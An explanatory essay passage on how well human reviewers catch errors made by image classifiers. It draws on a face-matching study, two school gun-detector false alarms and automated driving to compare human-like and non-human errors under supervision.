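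### What a human checker catches

A person who checks a classifier's answers can correct an error only by noticing it. Suppose the checker examines a share $a$ of the answers and would independently make a share $s$ of the classifier's errors. The errors that survive are those that nobody examined and those that the checker would have made too:

$$(1-a) + as = 1 - a(1-s)$$

For a completely non-human error, $s$ is 0. If the checker would make 40% of the human-like errors, the shares that survive are:

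| Share of answers examined | Non-human errors that survive | Human-like errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 46% |
| All | 0% | 40% |

If no one checks a classifier's output, human-like and non-human errors are equally likely to go uncorrected. The more carefully a person checks, the larger the share of the remaining errors that are human-like. A hospital where a doctor examines every image should therefore worry more about the errors that doctors would also make.

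The face-matching experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gives some measured values for $s$. People repeated only six of the models' 126 false matches (4.8%). They were wrong on about 30% of the 327 pairs that showed the same person.

The researchers included every pair that a model got wrong but only a small sample of those that both models got right, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often people miss matches in general. A model had missed 237 of the 327 pairs, and human errors were concentrated on those. If all the human errors fell on those 237 pairs, people repeated about 41% of the models' missed matches, around eight times the rate at which they repeated false matches.

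People rejected false matches most confidently when the two faces differed visibly in gender expression or ethnic appearance. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues had expected this, since people rely heavily on such differences to tell faces apart. The models' most obviously non-human errors were therefore also the easiest to correct. People were less certain about the false matches that both models made.

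The researchers then calculated the effect of having people review only some of the pairs, starting with those on which the two models disagreed and those with similarity scores near 0.5, where the models were least certain. Reviewing 10% of the pairs corrected 148 errors and raised the models' joint accuracy by about 3 points, from 93.5%. Most of the corrected errors were false matches. About 200 errors remained, some of which people might have corrected if less confident scores had placed those pairs earlier in the review.

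In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu and colleagues found that a team of people and AI classified ordinary photographs more accurately than people alone, AI alone or a team of AI models. If the classifiers had made exactly the same errors as the people, combining their answers would not have corrected any of them.

However, the face-matching result may be too optimistic about real checkers, because the participants judged the pairs without seeing the models' answers. An officer who has just read "match" on a screen may be more inclined to see one. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues mention Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false facial recognition hit, the first documented case of its kind in the United States. False matches from a search of a large database may also be harder to reject than those in the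 experiment, because the software picks out the faces most similar to the suspect's.

### Two false alarms at schools

Two incidents at American schools in 2025 illustrate how a human check can succeed or fail. Both schools used software that searches camera images for guns and sends possible sightings to people for review. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Reviewers cancelled the alert, but police came anyway. At a school in Florida, the school's software mistook a clarinet for a gun, and reviewers let the alert through.

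The bag of chips case fits the argument for human checkers, since the reviewers didn't share the software's mistake. But their decision didn't prevent the harm, because it didn't stop the response that the alert had triggered. A checker needs the authority and time to stop what happens next, and everyone who received the first message has to receive the correction. More human-like errors wouldn't have fixed that and would have made the reviewers more likely to confirm the alert.

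Mistaking the clarinet for a gun is closer to a human-like error. A clarinet is long, dark and narrow, and at least one person who looked at the image didn't rule out a gun. The reviewer may also have thought the alert was probably false and passed it on out of caution. That can be sensible when overlooking a real gun could get people killed, just as dermatologists biopsy many harmless moles to avoid missing a cancer. Two incidents are too few to show how often either kind of error gets past reviewers, but the Florida alarm shows that an error a person might have made can still be dangerous.

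### With and without a supervisor

When a classifier acts without supervision, the total harm from its errors depends on how often it makes each error and how much harm each one does, not on whether a person would have made the same error. Current evidence doesn't establish that non-human errors do more harm on average.

Even when no one supervises a system, developers and bystanders still need to anticipate its errors. Developers test a driving system in conditions they expect to be difficult, such as fog and darkness. A system that fails on a clear day because of an irrelevant pattern on a truck could pass all those tests. A pedestrian may step into the road in good light because she assumes any driver would see her, but a driverless car might not. These are good reasons to think that non-human errors are especially dangerous in unsupervised systems, although neither crash is direct evidence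 of this, since both cars had someone at the wheel.

The argument about safeguards is also stronger when nobody is watching the system, because protection then has to come from other machines, which may make the same errors. A backup with different sensors or training data should help more than a second copy of the same network. Trust matters mostly when people are deciding whether to adopt such a system.

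Non-human errors are usually less dangerous than human-like ones when a supervisor has enough time to check each result. A radiologist who reads every scan, or an examiner who compares two faces side by side, doesn't have to predict when the software will fail, because they can look at the images and disagree with it. Non-human errors are the easiest to correct this way, but human-like errors need another safeguard, such as a biopsy or another kind of test, because the supervisor may make the same mistake.

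Driving falls in between, because the supervisor has only seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that the Uber operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been attentive. People can easily correct an obvious error only if they are watching, and they have little reason to keep watching a system that hardly ever fails. Predictable errors would be an advantage here, whether or not they were human-like, because a driver who could anticipate them would know when to pay attention.

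Supervision also works better for some errors than for others, depending on what the supervisor sees. In experiments where people searched for a T among Ls with the help of mock AI markings, they had more trouble detecting the AI's misses than its false alarms. Many real systems make this worse by showing people only the cases that the software has flagged. If a gun detector misses a rifle in plain view, it sends no alert, so no reviewer sees the picture, even though any reviewer would recognize the rifle at once.
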